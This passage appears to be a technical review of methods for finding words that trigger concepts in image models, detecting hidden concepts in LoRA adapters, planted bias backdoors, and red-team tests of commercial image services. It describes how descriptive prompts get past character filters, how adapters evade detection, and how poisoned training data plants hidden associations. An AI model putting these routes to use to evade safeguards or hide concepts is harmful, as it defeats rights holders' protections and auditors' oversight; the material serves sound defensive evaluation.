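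| Method | Grounding, large budget | Grounding, small budget | Seconds per run, large budget | Seconds per run, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbGA | 0.088 | 0.034 | 473 | 13 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.080 | 0.035 | 313 | 78 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.077 | 0.077 | 15,319 | 15,319 |
| OPRO | 0.077 | 0.077 | 26,868 | 26,868 |
| GCG | 0.072 | 0.056 | 294 | 60 |
| DiscreteGA | 0.059 | 0.035 | 461 | 13 |
| PEZ | 0.024 | 0.012 | 223 | 24 |

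With the small budget, the two language-model methods did best by a wide margin. But the budgets equalise the number of candidates, not the computing time. EvoPrompt took more than four hours and OPRO seven and a half, while EmbGA took 13 seconds. Someone with ten minutes would do better to run EmbGA with its large population, which takes eight minutes and gives a grounding score of 0.088.

All of these scores are very low. A score of 0.088 over ten tokens is equivalent to less than one clearly relevant word, and PEZ's 0.024 is equivalent to one vaguely relevant token in every two results. Zheng and Fang acknowledge that the scores don't show reliable recovery of the concept.

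EmbGA's first place with the large budget is also fragile. EvoPrompt and OPRO had only one run each, and one more explicitly relevant word in any of the six results would have raised either method's average to about 0.092, above EmbGA's. The lead also depends on one concept, an old Chinese person eating noodles, for which EmbGA scored 0.209. Over the other five, its average falls to 0.063, level with GCG and behind OPRO (0.074) and AutoPrompt (0.068).

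The results do support the weaker conclusion that a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients and runs in minutes can find words about as relevant as those from methods that need gradients or hours of computing, though none of these methods finds many relevant words.

### High scores from words that describe nothing

The optimisers maximise alignment, which can rise without the words becoming more meaningful. Zheng and Fang also ran five of the methods on 300 ordinary photographs, allowing about 200 seconds per search. GCG and AutoPrompt had the highest alignment (0.465 and 0.463) but grounding scores of only 0.089 and 0.095. EmbGA had the best grounding (0.114), with an alignment of 0.445. DiscreteGA had nearly the same grounding as EmbGA (0.109) but lower alignment (0.413).

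Williams and colleagues give stronger evidence of the same problem. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each, and tried to recover the prompts from the images. Every optimiser they tested found strings of fragments with higher CLIP similarity to the images than the original prompts had, so CLIP similarity is a poor guide to the original prompt.

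The generated images confirm this. Williams and colleagues used FID, for which lower is better, to measure the distance between images from the recovered prompts and images from the original prompts. PRISM scored 262, and PEZ, the best of the optimisers, scored 280. BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model that described the picture without any search, scored 270. GCG was no better than random search, which suggests that its gradients contributed little.

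PEZ came last in one study and first among the optimisers in the other, probably because the studies measured different things. For the goblin picture, PEZ's tokens included "ytree" and "arbormates". These may influence an image model, but a language model that labels tokens one by one could easily label them as unrelated to the picture. The choice of measure should therefore depend on whether the searcher needs words that people can understand or only words that make the model produce the concept.

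Adding a readability term to the score improves the prompt's fluency more than its accuracy. AutoDAN, a gradient method that builds a prompt one token at a time, can favour tokens to which a language model assigns a high probability. For the same goblin, it produced "character from Magic Treefolk". This is fluent and evokes the right sort of creature, but Williams and colleagues could find no such title. A reviewer could mistake "Magic Treefolk" for a real franchise.

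### What the test images could show

In the EmbGA test, a language model combined each clean prompt with its concept to make ten new prompts, and Midjourney generated 50 images from each. Midjourney drew the president with a red tie because the prompt mentioned one, not because the model had a hidden association. Zheng and Fang then gave the optimisers the clean prompt, which didn't mention the tie.

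This tests whether an optimiser can find words for something visible in a set of pictures, but not whether the method would find an association that someone had implanted in a model, as in Backdooring Bias, the study that inspired the benchmark. With a real implant, the concept might appear in only some of the images, or alongside accidental patterns that a search could pick up instead.

Zheng and Fang also didn't put the recovered words into an image model. Grounding measures whether the words describe the concept, not whether they produce it. "Moustache" is an excellent description of Mario, but prompting with it may produce a stranger with a moustache. Neither alignment nor grounding can replace a trigger prompt's hit rate, which is how often the generated images show the intended concept.

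The evaluation of EmbGA also omits a captioner, a baseline that needs little compute and beat the optimisers in the work of Williams and colleagues. To find out what 500 pictures of a president have in common, someone could show some of them to a vision-language model and ask. EmbGA would have to outperform that method before it became the obvious choice.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

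People were arguing about nonsense words that produce pictures before most of these methods existed. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that OpenAI's image model had its own vocabulary. They could only send it prompts, so they asked for pictures that would contain writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The writing in the pictures was gibberish, which they then entered as a new prompt.

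"Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs or pests in about half the images. When Daras and Dimakis joined the last two phrases with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs. They said that the method didn't always work and that finding robust examples took a lot of experimenting.

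Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, soon challenged the claim. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reported that he got sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render" to the phrase for bugs. He also repeated an experiment in which two whales talked about food. Daras and Dimakis had obtained a string that produced seafood, but Hilton got "Evve waeles", which he considered either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reported that he conceded the phrase for birds worked every time.

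The most useful reply was an informal control in AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, which gave DALL-E 2 the string "wltlttf", taken from an old experiment with paint names, and got a crisp, identifiable set of images. A consistent set of pictures is therefore no evidence that a string has a special meaning. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* explains that DALL-E 2 had to produce something from any text.

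If nearly every string produces something recognisable, a person who tries enough of them will find some that seem to fit. If one nonsense string in 20 happened to produce birds, someone who tried 50 strings would have a 92% chance of finding at least one apparent word for "bird".

Luck is a less convincing explanation for a phrase that produces birds every time. The Conversation points out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family, and that DALL-E 2 split words into fragments before processing them. A made-up word could therefore share fragments with the names of real birds. Daras and Dimakis's explanation was that CLIP's text encoder gave the phrase a vector close to that of "bird", as it does for the strings that an optimiser finds. These explanations are compatible, since shared fragments could bring the vectors together.

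So the bird phrase was probably a trigger prompt for birds, but the evidence for a whole vocabulary was weak. To test such a claim, a searcher would write down the expected concept before feeding a string back to the model, generate many images, repeat the test with other words around the string, and compare the results with those from random strings of similar length. This comparison is also useful for any nonsense prompt from an optimiser.

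### Choosing a method

Access to the scoring model matters most. Someone testing a closed image service can download a public CLIP model, use its gradients to find words, and then try those words on the service. This works less well if the service uses a different text encoder or rewrites prompts.

| Access to the scoring model | Small budget | Large budget | Readability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
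| Weights and gradients | GCG or AutoPrompt | EmbGA, with GCG or AutoPrompt as a check | Poor unless the vocabulary is restricted |
| Embedding table and scores, no gradients | EmbGA with a small population | EmbGA with thousands of candidates | Mixed, with few relevant words |
| Outputs only | A captioner or PRISM | EvoPrompt or OPRO, over several hours | Good |

PEZ is fast and easy to run, and it was the baseline in the study of undisclosed adapters. But its low grounding scores make it a poor choice when a person has to interpret the answer. It better suits a red team that only wants to know whether some string without the name can produce the character.

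A company worried about generating a specific character or person by accident needs to find the trigger words that its customers might type. It should start with a captioner or a language model, then run EmbGA or GCG on a vocabulary restricted to ordinary words to look for any that the first step missed.

Methods that need only a score can also use the hit rate instead of alignment, which avoids the problems with CLIP. At 20 seeds per candidate, 100 candidates would take five hours on Playground. That is practical for EvoPrompt or OPRO, but a single generation of EmbGA with 4,000 candidates would take more than eight days. With EmbGA, it makes more sense to search by alignment and then spend about an hour measuring the hit rates of the best 20 or so results.

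## Searching when the concept is unknown

The methods so far need a target, such as a name, a set of pictures or a detector for the concept. A moderator of a site where people share LoRA adapters may have none of these. Suppose someone uploads an adapter described as "soft portrait lighting", with a few harmless sample pictures. It may change the lighting as described, or it may make the model draw a particular actress. The moderator can't search for her without knowing who she is.

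Sites rely heavily on what uploaders write about their own files. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this information as often incomplete, inconsistent or misleading on Civitai, a popular model-sharing site. Uploaders may also omit or disguise the training trigger, the word that the creator put in the captions of the training pictures and that users type to get the concept. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu and colleagues) cites a study in which 33,804 of 221,304 files on Civitai, about 15%, were flagged for targeting real people. That count is little help in estimating how many uploads hide a person, because nobody has flagged the hidden ones.

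One option is to check candidate concepts one at a time. PAIA, by Yuan and colleagues, compares how the model removes noise from pictures of a candidate with and without the adapter. This works for a list of known celebrities but can't find anyone who isn't on the list. SCOPE, by Qiu and colleagues, starts with only the adapter and the base model it was made for.

### What an adapter changes

An image model has many layers that multiply an incoming vector by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix W. A LoRA adapter leaves W as it is and adds a change ΔW, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

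ΔW = B · A

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 12,288. This is why adapters are small enough to share easily.

The low rank also limits what the adapter can respond to. For an incoming vector z, the size of the adapter's effect on the layer's output is given by

‖ΔW · z‖² = Σ σⱼ² · (vⱼ · z)²

Here the vⱼ are perpendicular directions, and σⱼ is the strength of the response along vⱼ. An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight such directions per layer. Suppose there are two, with strengths 5 and 1. A unit vector along the first changes the output by 5, a unit vector along the second changes it by 1, and a vector perpendicular to both doesn't change it.

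In layers that read the prompt, z represents a piece of text, so the directions with the greatest strengths indicate which words affect the adapter most. Qiu and colleagues assume that these directions belong to the concept the creator wanted. That concept appears throughout the training pictures, while a particular sofa or background may appear in only a few.

### Searching without drawing

SCOPE takes the two leading directions in each layer and scores a word by how well it matches both:

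g = (v₁ · h)² · (v₂ · h)²

where h is the word's vector, scaled to length 1. A word with squared matches of 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.09. One with 0.6 and 0.01 scores only 0.006, even though its matches add up to slightly more.

The program computes this score only in the text encoder and in the parts of cross-attention that read the prompt. Their input doesn't depend on the picture, so scoring a word takes no image generation. SCOPE sorts these layers into three groups, one for the text encoder and one for each half of the denoising network, and then works as follows:

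1. Collect whole words from the model's vocabulary, new words made by joining two or three fragments, and 3,000 common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts.
2. Score every candidate in each group of layers, and keep the best 30 words and 20 phrases per group.
3. Build prompts from three candidates per group. Score each candidate again inside the full prompt, because its vector depends on the words around it.
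4. Improve the prompts with a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 48 for 100 generations, and repeat this three times.
5. Draw images from a shortlist of the best prompts.

Fifty candidates in each of three groups give about 7.5 trillion possible sets of nine. The genetic algorithm scores roughly 14,400 prompts, plus more in a refinement step that swaps single candidates. Drawing each of the 14,400 on five seeds, with and without the adapter, would take eight and a half days at Playground's speed. Drawing the shortlist of at most 48 prompts the same way would produce up to 480 images and take about 40 minutes. These are rough estimates of the saving, since Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how long SCOPE takes and worked with different image models.

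### Choosing from the shortlist

A prompt can score highly because the adapter reacts strongly to it, even if the resulting images show nothing recognisable. SCOPE therefore generates images from each shortlisted prompt with and without the adapter, using the same five seeds. It converts the images into CLIP embeddings and discards any prompt whose images resemble one another less with the adapter than without it.

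It ranks the remaining prompts by

score(p) = consensus(p) + 0.5 · distinctiveness(p)

Each prompt's score is its consensus plus half its distinctiveness. Consensus is the average similarity between the prompt's adapter images and those from the other surviving prompts. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average similarity to images from the base model. Suppose one prompt has a consensus of 0.8 and a distinctiveness of 0.4, for a score of 1.0. Another prompt produces something bizarre that no other prompt produces, and has a consensus of 0.5 and a distinctiveness of 0.7, for a score of 0.85. The first prompt scores higher, although the second differs more from what the base model draws.

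The moderator receives the winning prompt and its images. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

### How well SCOPE works

The benchmark has 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. Qiu and colleagues trained 116 of them on real people or invented faces and collected the other 48 from public sites. They measure success by discrepancy, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between images from the returned prompt and the average direction of reference images of the concept. They count a discrepancy of 0.3 or less as a match.

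SCOPE was compared with several methods that look for any difference between two models. VisDiff (2024) describes in words how two sets of images differ. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the words whose pictures change most after someone adapts a model. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, which searches for prompts that make one model draw something the other doesn't. The main comparison used adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable training triggers, such as the person's name.

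| Method | Pictures of the concept supplied | Real people | Invented faces | Anime characters | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | No | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| PEZ | Yes | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| VisDiff | No | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| DriftScope | No | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| CompCon | No | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 | 0.475 |

SCOPE outperforms the three difference-finding methods by a very large margin, partly because the biggest change in an adapted model may not be the one its creator wanted. Laria and colleagues tested a method for removing nudity from an image model. The model had barely changed by the usual measure of image quality, but its accuracy on one category in a standard set of animal and vehicle pictures fell by 18.9 percentage points. A search for differences could easily return this kind of damage.

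The comparison with PEZ is harder to interpret because PEZ used pictures of the concept but had no access to the adapter. Its search therefore could not reveal that this adapter responds to "elise rowan", the name Qiu and colleagues gave to one invented face.

SCOPE also chooses its final prompt with the same CLIP model that the researchers use to measure discrepancy, which could make its results look better than they are. The effect is probably small, because SCOPE still scored 0.130 without that stage, using the weights alone. However, the researchers used no human judges, and CLIP similarity may not show whether someone who knows the actress would recognise the face, which is what the moderator needs to know.

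Artistic styles were harder, with a mean discrepancy of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on Stable Diffusion XL, both just below 0.3.

A second test measured specificity by checking each adapter for its true concept and for one other concept. SCOPE had an F1 score of 0.980, compared with 0.953 for PAIA and 0.940 for PEZ. The published rates are consistent with a set of 51 adapters, which would mean that SCOPE made two mistakes in 102 decisions and PAIA made five. That difference is too small to establish which is better.

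All five of PAIA's mistakes were false alarms, about 10% of the wrong concepts it checked. If that rate held for a list of 1,000 celebrities, every adapter would produce about 100 false alarms. SCOPE had a single false alarm, a rate of 2%, but that would still mean 20 wrong names per adapter. Someone should therefore look at SCOPE's pictures before anyone matches them against a long list.

### Which parts do the work

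Qiu and colleagues removed or changed parts of SCOPE and ran the search again.

| Version | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.114 |
| No image stage | 0.130 |
| Random combinations of the chosen words, no genetic algorithm | 0.135 |
| The highest-scoring single words, put together | 0.173 |
| Image stage without consensus | 0.208 |
| Random directions instead of the leading ones | 0.334 |
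| No use of the weights to choose or combine words | 0.393 |
| The weakest directions instead of the leading ones | 0.398 |

The choice of directions matters most, which supports the assumption that the main concept shapes the leading directions. Once SCOPE has chosen its words, the genetic algorithm adds fairly little. Combining the words with the best individual scores does worse than combining words at random, probably because the best words tend to be similar and because a word's score changes when it is combined with others.

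Removing only the consensus term (0.208) was worse than removing the whole image stage (0.130). Without consensus, the image stage favours the prompt that differs most from the base model, which is often an oddity. The difference-finding methods have the same weakness.

### Why the prompt need not contain the trigger

SCOPE returns strange-looking prompts. For an adapter trained on Brad Pitt, the prompt included "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt". For Chun-Li, a video game fighter, it included "chunligirl". For a watercolour style whose training trigger was "watercolor painting", the prompt combined "watercolour" with phrases about forests.

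They can work because the layers receive vectors, not spellings. Any text whose vectors point in the adapter's leading directions will activate it, whether that text is the trigger, a fragment of it or a related description. "bradldpitt" can activate this adapter even though He and colleagues found that small misspellings usually stop a name from producing its character. It keeps "brad" and "pitt" intact as fragments, and SCOPE selected it because this adapter responds to it.

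Most of these prompts contain large parts of the name, so they are not indirect anchors. This doesn't matter to a moderator, who wants to know what is in the file and may even learn the person's name from the prompt. Someone looking for generic words that customers might type by accident would have to ban those parts of the name and search again.

### Adapters that resist discovery

A creator who wants to hide a person can use a meaningless string as the training trigger. Qiu and colleagues trained matched pairs of adapters on the same pictures, one with a readable name and the other with a meaningless string of letters and digits. The mean discrepancy was 0.129 with the readable names and 0.252 with the meaningless strings.

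The average for opaque triggers is still below 0.3, but invented faces on Stable Diffusion XL averaged 0.358, which is too high to count as a match. Real people averaged 0.224 and 0.204 on the two models. The base models may have been trained on images of these public figures, which could make them easier to generate with other words. A private individual who wasn't in the training data would be more like an invented face, and a reviewer would also be less likely to recognise them.

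The 0.114 in the main comparison is therefore optimistic for deceptive uploads. All 48 public adapters in the benchmark also had readable triggers, so the only opaque cases are adapters the researchers trained themselves.

The researchers also tested SCOPE against a creator who knows how it works and trains the adapter to spread its response evenly over many directions. This training cut the measured concentration of the response by 90%. About 86% of the altered adapters could still produce their concept when given the training trigger, and SCOPE missed the concept in only 4.0% of those.

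These percentages fit 25 working adapters out of 29, one of which escaped. The 95% interval for one in 25 runs from about 1% to 20%, so the true evasion rate could be much higher than 4%. The attacked adapters also had readable triggers. An uploader could combine an opaque trigger with the altered training, and nobody has reported how well SCOPE handles that combination.

A simpler way to avoid SCOPE is to use a trigger in Chinese or Arabic script, because it searches only English words in plain Latin characters. It also looks for one main concept, so it may reveal only one of several equally strong concepts in an adapter. The tests leave out newer transformer-based image models and adapters already merged into a full model.

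### Finding where two models differ

CompCon addresses a more general question and works on any two image models whose images a searcher can obtain. It looks for an attribute that one model adds and the other doesn't, and for the kind of prompt that brings it out. In the first stage, both models generate three images for each of 50 prompts. GPT-4o then compares the images side by side and lists things that appear more often in the first model's images, such as "flames".

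CLIP then checks each attribute on the whole set of starting prompts. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the attribute's name and the two models' images, a prompt counts as diverging when

s₁ > t and s₁ − s₂ > δ

In the benchmark test below, Dunlap and colleagues set t to 0.2 and δ to 0.05. Similarities of 0.27 and 0.20 would count, but 0.27 and 0.24 would not.

The second stage looks for the words responsible:

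1. GPT-4o reads up to 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, and describes what only the diverging ones have in common.
2. It writes 25 new prompts that fit the description but don't mention the attribute.
3. Both models draw the new prompts, and CLIP labels them as diverging or not.
4. The labelled prompts join the collection, and the loop repeats. The description with the highest share of diverging prompts wins.

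Dunlap and colleagues compared PixArt with SDXL-Lightning and found that PixArt drew flames for prompts about strong emotions and wet streets for bleak city scenes, while SDXL-Lightning drew mandala patterns for serene, cosmic prompts. In the wet-streets case, the share of diverging prompts rose from 8% (2 of 25) in the first round to 52% (13 of 25) in the last. With so few prompts per round, a searcher should confirm the final rate on new prompts.

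PixArt drew old men for traditional professions, and SDXL-Lightning drew women with glasses for office jobs. OpenBias, a tool that examines one model at a time, missed the glasses, the flames and the wet streets.

To test the methods against known answers, Dunlap and colleagues created 60 artificial differences. They used a single model and added the attribute to one prompt in each pair, for example by changing "a quiet lake" to "a quiet lake in neon colours". They mixed in 200 prompts with no planted difference. GPT-4o scored each method's answer 1 if it matched the correct one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. CompCon's best guess at the attribute averaged 0.60, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. Its best description of the prompts averaged 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five.

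VisDiff nevertheless beat CompCon in the adapter comparison. A likely reason is that CompCon's instructions forbid its prompts from mentioning the attribute. This restriction suits a search for indirect associations, but it is a disadvantage in a test of how closely the images match the hidden concept. VisDiff's answer is a description of the images, which Qiu and colleagues used directly as the prompt.

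The description that CompCon returns can also miss the real cause. In one case, it attributed the menacing look of some images to prompts that give feelings to objects. But most of the prompts it had generated also alliterated, as in "terrified teapot", which the description didn't mention. A searcher could test the explanation with prompts like "terrified kettle", which don't alliterate. CLIP also sometimes wrongly marks a prompt as diverging, as it did when both models had drawn formal clothes.

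CompCon costs about 50 cents to find the attributes and 2 cents for each further round on one attribute, not counting image generation. Each round takes about five minutes. Its main limitation for finding famous characters is that it reports only differences between two models, so it misses Mario if both models draw him for "videogame, plumber".

### Associations that someone planted

Some associations are deliberate. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone who can add pictures to a model's training data can make a pair of ordinary words produce an attribute that neither word mentions. In the paper's main example, prompts containing both "president" and "writing" tend to produce a bald president in a red tie. The picture still fits the prompt, so a user has little reason to suspect anything.

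They measured this on 300 varied prompts per case, with 20 seeds each. The one-word columns below give the average for the two words used separately.

| Word pair | Planted attribute | Both words, altered model | Both words, clean model | One word, altered model | One word, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
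| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 68.5% | 8.6% | 48.8% | 15.3% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% | 18.2% | 32.6% | 13.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% | 43.9% | 36.2% | 27.6% |

An auditor needs the clean model as a baseline. Seeing old people in 69% of the pictures might lead an auditor to suspect tampering, but the clean model already produced them in 44%. On varied prompts, the planted attributes also appear in well under 100% of pictures. Naseh and colleagues consider this an advantage for an attacker, because users are more likely to notice an attribute that appears every time. In the two cases they tested, further training on clean pictures made the planted attributes less frequent, but still more frequent than in a clean model.

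An auditor can't test every pair of words. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs or adjectives make a million pairs, and generating 20 images of each on Playground would take more than three years. Testing single words first would take under two and a half days and might expose the professor case, where one word alone often produces the attribute. Single-word tests would probably miss the president in the red tie. Reliably telling a rate of 9.8% from one of 4.4% takes about 350 images per word from each model, and the auditor would already have to know to count red ties.

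CompCon could help an auditor who has a clean version of the model, but only if enough of its starting prompts happen to contain both words. For someone worried about political images, starting with hundreds of prompts about politicians doing ordinary things should improve the odds. Dunlap and colleagues likewise recommend taking the starting prompts from a single domain.

Models with planted associations are useful for testing such searches because the right answer is known, and researchers have already run such tests on text models. *AutoDebias* (2025) used Naseh and colleagues' technique to make 17 altered image models as test cases for a method of removing bias. Testing CompCon on the same models could show how often it finds the planted attribute and the words that trigger it. Zheng and Fang's benchmark for EmbGA can't show this because it reuses the word pairs but not the altered models.

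### What each method needs

| Method | Access | What the searcher must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Weights of the adapter and base model | Nothing else | A prompt and its images |
| DriftScope | Weights of both models | Nothing else | A ranked list of words |
| PAIA | Weights of both models | Pictures of a suspected concept | Yes or no |
| CompCon | Images from both models | A broad set of starting prompts | An attribute and the kind of prompt that produces it |
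| VisDiff | Images from both models | Prompts for making the images | A description of the difference |
| EmbGA | Images from one model, plus a separate CLIP model | A suspicious prompt | Words for what the prompt leaves out |

A model-sharing site has the weights of every upload and usually knows the base model, so it can run SCOPE first, then use PAIA to check for any concept the images lead it to suspect. A company that fine-tunes its own image model has both the original and the fine-tuned version, so it can run CompCon or DriftScope before release.

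An outsider testing a closed service can see only its images. They can compare these with another model's images, but the two models will differ in many harmless ways. Laria and colleagues point out that when models differ in architecture, training data and procedure at once, comparing them can't identify the cause of a difference between their images.

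## Using the words found to test and protect image services

The simplest way to stop an image service from drawing Mario is to refuse every prompt that contains his name. This filter will pass any red-team test that uses only his name, but a customer who types "videogame, plumber" may still get a picture of him. Only a test with indirect anchors like these can show whether the service withholds the character.

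A company should report results for prompts that name a character separately from results for prompts that only describe it, because an average can hide the difference. Sakurai and colleagues tested their safeguard on ten characters. Three prompt templates used the character's name, and other prompts described the character without it, such as "A famous mouse character from an old American animation". Their published score averages over the groups of prompts. Suppose a safeguard blocks every name but lets 40% of the descriptions produce the character. If both kinds of prompt had equal weight, its score would be 20%, the same as for a safeguard that fails on 20% of each kind. Both safeguards need to handle descriptions better, but the second also needs to block names more reliably.

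A test also needs words that the developers haven't used. If they build a safeguard around "overalls" and "red cap" and then test it with those words, they learn only that it handles those words. A red team can avoid this by giving the developers half the words it finds and keeping the other half for testing. Near-duplicates such as "red cap" and "red hat" should go in the same half.

### From open models to deployed services

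To test how well their anchors carry over to VideoFusion, He and colleagues counted detections across all 50 characters for keyword lists of different lengths. They report only selected examples for DALL-E 3, with no rate.

In March 2026, 60-word descriptions from Hoag and colleagues led DALL-E 3 to produce recognisable content for 39% of superhero and villain prompts, 19% of video game prompts, 15% of cartoon and manga prompts and 2% of celebrity prompts. This study and the earlier one used different characters and different language models to write the descriptions, and OpenAI may have changed the service in between. Still, the pictures from the earlier study were probably not rare flukes.

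### Fourteen systems in March 2026

The July 2026 technical report by Hoag and colleagues is the broadest recent measurement of this kind. The report is from Sony AI, whose parent group owns film and game businesses and so has an interest in the subject. The researchers ran three open models (FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and PixArt-Sigma) on their own machines. They used the providers' APIs to reach eleven commercial systems: three each from Stability AI and Google, two each from OpenAI and Amazon, and one from Runway.

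The prompts cover 201 characters, celebrities and logos in five formats.

| Prompt type | Name included | Content | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | "A depiction of", then the name, category and origin | 201 |
| Diluted | Yes | The basic prompt plus a description of about 60 words | 402 |
| Keywords | No | Up to 50 keywords | 402 |
| Short description | No | About 30 words | 402 |
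| Long description | No | About 60 words | 402 |

Each system made two images per prompt unless it refused. The detector described earlier, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then checked each image. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the system refused, and the occurrence rate is the share of all prompts, including refused ones, that led to recognisable content.

Averaged over the fourteen systems, the occurrence rate was about 50% for prompts with names and 27% to 28% for prompts without names. The rate for nameless prompts was similar whether they were keywords, short descriptions or long ones. The systems refused only 7% to 8% of these prompts.

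Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 refused about 80% of prompts with names. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly all of those in the other four categories. The published figures by category imply that they refused far fewer 60-word descriptions, about 42% for Titan, 18% for Nova Canvas and 7% for Gen-4. Gen-4 produced recognisable content from 43% of the long descriptions of superheroes and villains. A red team that tested only names would have wrongly concluded that Runway blocked almost all attempts to generate superheroes.

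The last column below divides the occurrence rate by the share of prompts that the system answered.

| System | Refused | Recognisable, of all prompts | Recognisable, of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Stability AI's three commercial models | 1% | 38–42% | 38–42% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 52% |
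| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 34% |

Titan refused half of the prompts, but when it answered, its pictures contained recognisable content as often as those of FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing. The comparison is rough because the prompts Titan answered included a larger share of logos. Still, it suggests that Titan's protection comes mostly from refusing prompts and that the underlying model can draw these characters.

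DALL-E 3 showed the opposite pattern, refusing far fewer prompts than Amazon's models but returning images that were recognisable only about a fifth of the time. Prompt rewriting is a likely reason, since a service that rewords a request can return a different character without refusing. Hoag and colleagues found that OpenAI's published account of DALL-E 3's safety measures mentions intellectual property only under "Prompt Transformations". A red team that counted only refusals would miss this kind of safeguard.

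Refusal rates also depend on the category. The three strictest systems refused 1% to 2% of logo prompts, while DALL-E 3 refused 24%, its highest rate in any category. Google's two Imagen models refused more than 5% of prompts only in the superheroes and villains category. Good results on characters such as Batman are therefore poor evidence that a service also protects company logos.

### Reading the refusal and occurrence rates

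The refusal rates may be higher than ordinary customers would see. Hoag and colleagues gave the language model each target's category and origin, such as "DC Comics", and warn that this extra context may have triggered more refusals. One prompt for the Apple logo, for instance, omits the name but mentions a multinational technology company headquartered in California. The researchers add that services may use language models in their own safeguards, and these safeguards could react more strongly to prompts that another language model wrote.

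The occurrence rates, on the other hand, may understate how well good anchors can work. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote the descriptions, and nobody ranked them or selected the ones that worked. Its description of Wonder Woman gives her "long, flowing golden hair", although her hair is dark. Its description of the actor Daniel Craig mentions short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit many men. A search that collected and ranked words for each target could well do better than 28%.

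The detector accepts any recognisable content, so the 27% to 28% doesn't measure how often the intended targets appeared. This measure suits a company worried about all famous characters, but not one that has promised to withhold a particular character.

The services' error codes rarely explain a refusal. A provider may have matched a name on a list, judged the prompt risky or rejected the finished picture, but it returns the same code in each case. Nano Banana had no code for filtered content, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals. They also note that measuring how much the safeguards reduce recognisable content would require comparing results with the safeguards on and off. Only the provider can do that, and its internal red team should, because otherwise a model's poor image generation can be mistaken for effective safeguards.

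### Rewriting the prompt

He et al. simulated DALL-E's rewriting step on Playground. They gave GPT-4 a modified version of the DALL-E instructions that other people had gotten the system to reveal. The modified instructions tell GPT-4 not to name or describe copyrighted characters, and instead to describe a specific, different character in about 60 words.

When the user typed only a character's name, rewriting the prompt cut the average number of characters detected from 30.3 of 50 to 14.3. The pictures also matched the general request slightly better, and the score for this, CONS, rose from 0.75 to 0.80. This is probably because a 60-word prompt gives the model more detail to draw than a bare name.

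The rewritten prompt for "Mario" shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 replaced his name with an indirect anchor by asking for a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap.

He and colleagues counted how many of each character's top five LAION keywords appeared in the rewritten prompts. Rewrites that still produced the character contained 0.667 of these words on average, compared with 0.387 for those that didn't. This supports the idea that leftover keywords cause failures, but they can't explain all of them, because an average of 0.667 means that at least a third of the failed rewrites contained none of the five words.

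The difference could also come from the characters themselves. Some may be both easy for the model to draw and hard to describe without their usual keywords. A better test would be to replace only the keywords in the failed rewrites and generate images again from the same seeds. If the characters disappeared, that would show that the keywords had caused them to appear.

A service can use the ranking methods to choose among rewrites of a prompt. He and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 versions for each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the character's name. The closest versions produced 20 of the 50 characters and the most distant produced 12. Sending the most distant version to the image model therefore looks promising, though it still produced nearly a quarter of the characters. A service could also give the rewriter a list of anchors to avoid for each character,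 but the study didn't test this.

### Steering away from the words

A negative prompt works through the same guidance formula that strengthens an ordinary prompt. The system replaces the empty prompt with the negative prompt n:

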